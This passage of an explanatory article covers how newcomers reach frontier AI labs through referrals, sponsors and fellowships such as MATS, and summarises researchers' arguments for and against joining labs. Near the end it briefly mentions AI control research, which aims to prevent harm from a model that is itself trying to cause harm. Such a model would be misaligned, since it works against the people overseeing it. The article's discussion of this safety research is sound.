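The results help explain why earlier studies of referrals disagreed. Referred workers performed better than other hires in a study of a call centre, worse in one of bank tellers, and about the same in one of nine firms. An employer that trusts referrals will accept referred candidates with weaker résumés, so its referred and other hires may perform equally well even though the referrals were informative. When Pallais and Sands simulated this with their own data, the gap between referred and other hires shrank from 13 points to 3. A lab could likewise find that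 its sponsored recruits perform no better than its other staff and wrongly conclude that its sponsors have poor judgement.

### The people nobody counted

Nobody has done a comparable experiment at a frontier lab. The evidence there is mainly stories from people who got in, so it suffers from survivorship bias, which means judging a strategy only by the people it worked for. Patel interviewed Douglas and Bricken because they had succeeded. Other people surely worked until 2am on projects that no senior researcher like Bradbury ever saw, but nobody knows how many. The closest figure to a success rate comes from Anthropic's take-home test, which more than 1,000 people took and which led to dozens of hires, but that was an open test with no sponsor involved.

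The sponsors' record has the same problem. Besides himself, Douglas named only Enrique as a success. He didn't mention any failures, and Patel didn't ask about them. There may have been none, but a lab can't estimate the success rate from two successes without knowing how many attempts there were.

The stories can still show how backing works, and that a lab will sometimes give an outsider important work. They also give some idea of what would have happened without it. Douglas had been ranked about 42nd in the world in men's foil fencing and had narrowly missed going to the Olympics. He said fencing taught him he could become world-class at something by working extremely hard. Someone like that might well have reached a lab by another route. Bricken thinks he would probably have applied to Anthropic anyway, but at least a year later. If so, meeting Hume mainly saved him time. But a year matters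 in a field that moves this fast, and Bricken joined his team when it had only five people.

Bricken put luck first when Patel asked him to explain his success. He said he met Hume only because Hume happened to be in a group that Bricken joined at a conference. He also said he had been "very privileged to have a really nice safety net", which let him take risks. Douglas called himself lucky to be at a stage of life when he could work every hour of the week without giving up as much as others would.

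A safety net affects who can attempt what either of them did, though it doesn't replace the work, and plenty of people who have one never try. Someone who supports a family, or who needs a second job to pay the rent, can't easily add more than 30 hours of unpaid research to a working week. If a lab treats those hours as proof of drive, it will miss driven people who don't have the time.

### Bias or taste?

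Douglas and Patel disagreed about how far a lab should trust senior researchers who back candidates. Douglas defended the standard interviews as "debiasing", and Patel replied that what one person calls bias another calls taste.

Patel is right that taste can be informative. On oDesk, referrers knew things about people that their résumés didn't show. But relying on referrals can hurt applicants who don't have one. In the simulation based on the same data, Pallais and Sands had an employer hire the most promising half of the applicants. Using résumés alone, it hired 39% of those without a referral. When it could also see who had been referred, it hired only 9% of them. The proportion of work that its recruits submitted rose only slightly, from 78.5% to 79.1%.

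Referrers can also overlook people they could recommend. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) tested this in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* during a drive to recruit survey interviewers in Malawi. The sample was 767 applicants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*. Women made up 38% of the people who responded to flyers. Beaman and colleagues then asked each of these applicants to refer someone. When applicants could name anyone, only 30% of the people they named were women, mainly because 77% of the men chose another man.

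Some of the men were offered a bonus if the person they referred did well in the selection tests, but this made almost no difference to how often they chose women. Women chose other women 43% of the time, but the people they referred were, if anything, slightly less likely to qualify, so their choices didn't make up for the men's.

The referrers in Malawi were job applicants recommending possible rivals for short contracts, so staff at an AI lab might behave differently. Beaman and colleagues acknowledge such limits, but they point to observational studies, mostly from rich countries, in which women also gain less than men from informal contacts. A sponsor who finds people through public work has some protection against this. Bradbury found Douglas this way, and Douglas mentions no friend they had in common. But the sponsor still decides whose posts to read and whom to write to, and interviews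 can't help people who are never contacted.

The Malawi experiment also suggests a partial remedy. When Beaman and colleagues let men refer only a woman, the men made a referral as often as those who could refer only a man, and the women they named were just as likely to qualify.

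## Should someone who wants to work on AI safety take this route?

A senior researcher's backing can get someone into safety research as well as capabilities research. Safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't, while capabilities researchers try to make the systems more powerful. Among safety researchers, Trenton Bricken's case is the closest to Douglas's. He works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

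### A conversation at a conference

Bricken had entered graduate school to design proteins with machine learning. In his first year he cancelled a lab rotation and took up neuroscience without an adviser. He told Patel he had "no business there at all". His first paper connected the cerebellum, a part of the brain, with attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. His next project was about sparsity in neural networks, which means that only a few artificial neurons are active at any moment.

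Anthropic was interested in sparsity too. Its interpretability team was trying to build models whose neurons were active only occasionally, because researchers have a better chance of working out what such neurons respond to. Bricken happened to mention his work when he met Hume at a conference, and drafts of the sparsity paper led to his residency and then his job at Anthropic.

During that period Bricken also went to Berkeley as a visiting researcher to work with Bruno Olshausen, whom he credits with basically inventing sparse coding in 1997. Sparse coding describes each input as a mix of a few entries from a large dictionary. Anthropic's team later used the method to separate the many concepts that share a model's neurons.

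Bradbury wrote to Douglas after seeing his questions online. Douglas's blog was about robots, so Bradbury had to guess how he would do on other problems, and Google spent two or three months teaching him after hiring him. Bricken met Hume in person and had a draft Hume could read, on something Hume's colleagues were already studying. Anthropic gave Bricken a temporary post before a permanent one. He was also less of an outsider than Douglas, since he was already a graduate student writing papers and would probably have applied to Anthropic eventually.

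An outsider can choose a research question that a safety team is working on. They can't plan to meet the right person at a conference, but if they do, they will have something to talk about.

### Fellowships that find the mentor

Two programmes now arrange such meetings. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs newcomers with senior researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. The Anthropic Fellows Program pairs them with Anthropic researchers for four months.

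At MATS, language models do the early sorting and senior researchers make the final choice. For the summer of 2026, a model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Models then scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. The highest scorers applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. The figures come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

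| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Competition is growing. The previous cohort drew 1,296 completed applications, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

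MATS (2026) also found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in, but not who did well afterwards. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and they are more alike than applicants as a whole, so the true link may be stronger. Even so, a rejection from MATS doesn't show that someone can't do the work.

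Personal backing still seems to count. Twenty-three people trained by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind applied in the same round, and 14 fell short in the central scoring, but mentors ranked eight of those 14, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* Nanda runs his own selection, so some of those rankings may be his. He may see something the score misses, or he may favour people he knows. MATS couldn't tell which, because it had no ratings of their later work when it ran the analysis in May 2026.

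MATS doesn't require experience in machine learning. But in practice applicants need some tangible research to show, Labenz says in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with the programme's co-director Ryan Kidd. They still have to do the kind of work that Douglas and Bricken did, but they can be sure someone or something will read it, even if a language model reads it first.

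Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort received $5,000 a month from MATS, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. MATS staff wrote in January 2026 that about three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. By May MATS had 527 alumni. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Many of them would probably have entered the field anyway. To measure how much MATS helped, someone would have to track similar applicants it rejected.

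In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented among the 123 people who answered.

Anthropic began its own fellowship programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. Anthropic now asks for neither publications nor earlier experience in machine learning, according to Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The programme doesn't guarantee a job, but Anthropic reported in one listing that over 40% of past fellows had received a full-time offer, and in another that 25–50% had. These figures cover only people who had already won a place, so an applicant's odds of a job offer are lower.

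### Nanda's fifty

When Nanda spoke to Wiblin in July 2025, he had mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS scholars.

Seven out of 50 is 14%, but all 50 had already found a mentor, so this isn't the success rate of people who contact researchers. The other 43 didn't necessarily fail, since some may have been working at nonprofits or in government, or still studying. The figure shows that one mentor can help a fair number of people towards the labs, but not how many would have got there without him.

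Nanda recommends writing in public as well as sending researchers short, specific emails. He once challenged himself to publish a blog post every day for a month to overcome his perfectionism, and the posts helped build up the field of interpretability. He also posted an unedited three-hour video of himself reading a well-known paper, which got about 30,000 views. A reader of the interview pointed out that Nanda also has two gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably helped him too.

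### Working on someone else's question

Newcomers who depend on one senior person often end up working on that person's problem. Some MATS mentors offer a choice of projects, while others, such as a team building cybersecurity tests, assign the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. One large group of mentors begins with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from several organisations pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas, and they have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences.

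Beginners often benefit from working on a mentor's question, because choosing a research question is hard and the mentor has a reason to care about the answer. But it can also take them away from what they came to do. Douglas had wanted to scale up models to solve robotics, and Bradbury's backing led him to work on making Gemini more capable. That suited Douglas, who sees AI as one of the best chances of a wonderful future. Someone who accepted the same offer hoping to make AI safer would have spent those years mostly on capabilities research.

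The line between safety and capabilities work isn't always clear. Nanda argues that good safety work usually makes a model more useful, since people want models that do what they ask. He would ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. That question also matters for applicants to Anthropic's fellowship, which by June 2026 covered security and general machine learning as well as safety.

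A senior person's attention can also make an offer harder to judge. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov recalls leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI in 2022 until one of Anthropic's co-founders invited him in to talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov found the conversation great fun, and the co-founder mentioned that serious people in Washington trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join Anthropic.

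Anthropic had told Vendrov he could help set its strategy for beneficial uses of AI, but he found that others had already made most of the decisions. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working more hours to fit them in. Vendrov wrote this from memory about a few months in a junior role when Anthropic was much smaller, so it is weak evidence about the company today.

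### The case for working inside a lab

Safety-minded people also disagree about whether to join frontier labs at all. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin that a leading AI company can reduce risk in ways outsiders can't. He said it can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pressures other companies to improve. It can also study its own models and tell the world how dangerous they are.

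Karnofsky compares this to a campaign for cage-free eggs that Open Philanthropy funded. Companies often agreed to a cheap change after a few protests, while changing the law would have been far harder. He accepts that such changes improve a situation without making it good, and he thinks reducing AI risk to a low level will take government policy.

Critics reply that companies like Anthropic speed up a dangerous race. Karnofsky thinks most of the competitors don't want to slow down anyway. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and less cautious people would take over. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success through his wife, its co-founder and president. He also thinks groups outside the labs can do just as much good.

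Rohin Shah, who leads the team working on the safety of highly general AI at Google DeepMind, gave a more practical reason in December 2025. He told Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas but needed people to get them into Gemini. The model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed and skill in many languages, and a change that improves safety can make it worse at any of the others. Shah wants more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", which takes more software engineering and less original research than before.

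This is encouraging for people with Douglas's talent for getting past organisational obstacles. Shah is less worried than many others in the field. He thinks a catastrophe from misaligned AI is plausible but doesn't expect one by default.

Nanda advises anyone joining a lab to have a plan. He thinks joining simply because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but people can do much better. At Google DeepMind, a few senior people negotiate with the rest of the company. Most others help by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code, which makes it easier for decision-makers to say yes.

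### The case against

Joe Carlsmith went through the objections to his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The most basic is that frontier labs do more harm than good by hastening the arrival of AI that could destroy humanity, and that people shouldn't work for such organisations. Another is that the world most needs to restrain AI development, and that people can push for this better from outside the companies that would resist it.

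Other objections concern the effect on employees and on the field. Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that they may start to think alike. Employees may speak less freely, absorb their colleagues' views or hesitate to do anything that lowers the value of their shares. The public may see safety researchers' presence there as an endorsement of the company.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a person can do good there even if the company does harm overall. He wants both safety research and restraint, and says labs can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. He has a weaker answer to the worry about concentrating talent, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks a wiser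 world would not let any company build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with today's knowledge.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, shared many of these fears. In September 2026 he resigned and said he was quitting the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also argued that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

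Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but that anyone under pressure to race has to cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed at the company, which he thought was trying its best.

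Coxon built models and Hubinger works on making them safe, so they had different jobs to justify. Coxon's objection applies most directly to jobs like Douglas's. Karnofsky's argument can also justify those jobs, since a company can't lead by example from the frontier unless somebody keeps it there. But an engineer who relies on that argument has to trust the company's leaders to use their position well, and even Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. A safety researcher depends less on that trust and can at least check whether the lab adopts their work.

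### Before accepting an offer

Someone with an offer should ask what they would work on for the first six months, and who could change that. They should also ask what the lab would do differently if the project succeeded. If the sponsor can't answer that, the project may have little effect on safety however well it goes. Vendrov's experience suggests also asking which decisions are still open.

How much time the sponsor has also matters. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, often get two or three hours. Nanda warns that managing people and doing research are different skills, and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are so busy. Former trainees, especially any who left early, are a good source on what a sponsor is like as a supervisor.

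Sponsors also leave or step down. Bradbury has since left Google for Anthropic, and the head of Nanda's team stepped down a few months after Nanda arrived. Nanda took over as head, but another newcomer might have lost their only ally. It helps to get to know other senior people early.

The best time to negotiate the freedom to disagree is before starting. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval for what he wrote about his work there, but could write freely about anything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. A junior recruit has less bargaining power, but can still ask for the rules in writing and privately note what would make them resign.

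Carlsmith also tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his shares in it lose their value. A reader objected that someone who helps to evaluate Claude shouldn't hold shares at all. Carlsmith decided to accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, but to keep the question open. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said that shares influenced their judgement far less than friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job did. If that is typical, people who want to stay independent need friends outside the company at least as much as savings.

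### Which way in?

For someone with some research to show and no contacts in a lab, a fellowship is a better option than waiting for a sponsor. The first application to MATS takes an hour or two, and a fellow can try out the work and the mentor before committing to a job. Fewer than 6% of applicants got an offer for summer 2026, so relying on MATS alone is risky. But MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, and people who apply again do better than first-time applicants.

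Independent organisations suit people who want to criticise the labs or campaign for limits on AI. People there can still influence what the labs do. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named work on AI control by Redwood Research, an independent group. AI control aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and Shah expects to rely on arguments of this kind to show that Gemini is safe. People who want to develop their own research agenda may prefer a PhD, where Nanda thinks they often get more freedom than in industry. He adds that they needn't finish it if something better comes along.

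An engineer who can already do what Shah describes should just apply, since an ordinary application takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone noticing them first. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Nanda wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, but he recommends labs that care less about safety only to people who know how to get things done in an organisation, can make their own opportunities, don't mind working with colleagues they disagree with on important matters, and think independently. He finds it hard to hold very different views from the people around him, and he thinks anyone who finds it as hard probably shouldn't join one of these labs.
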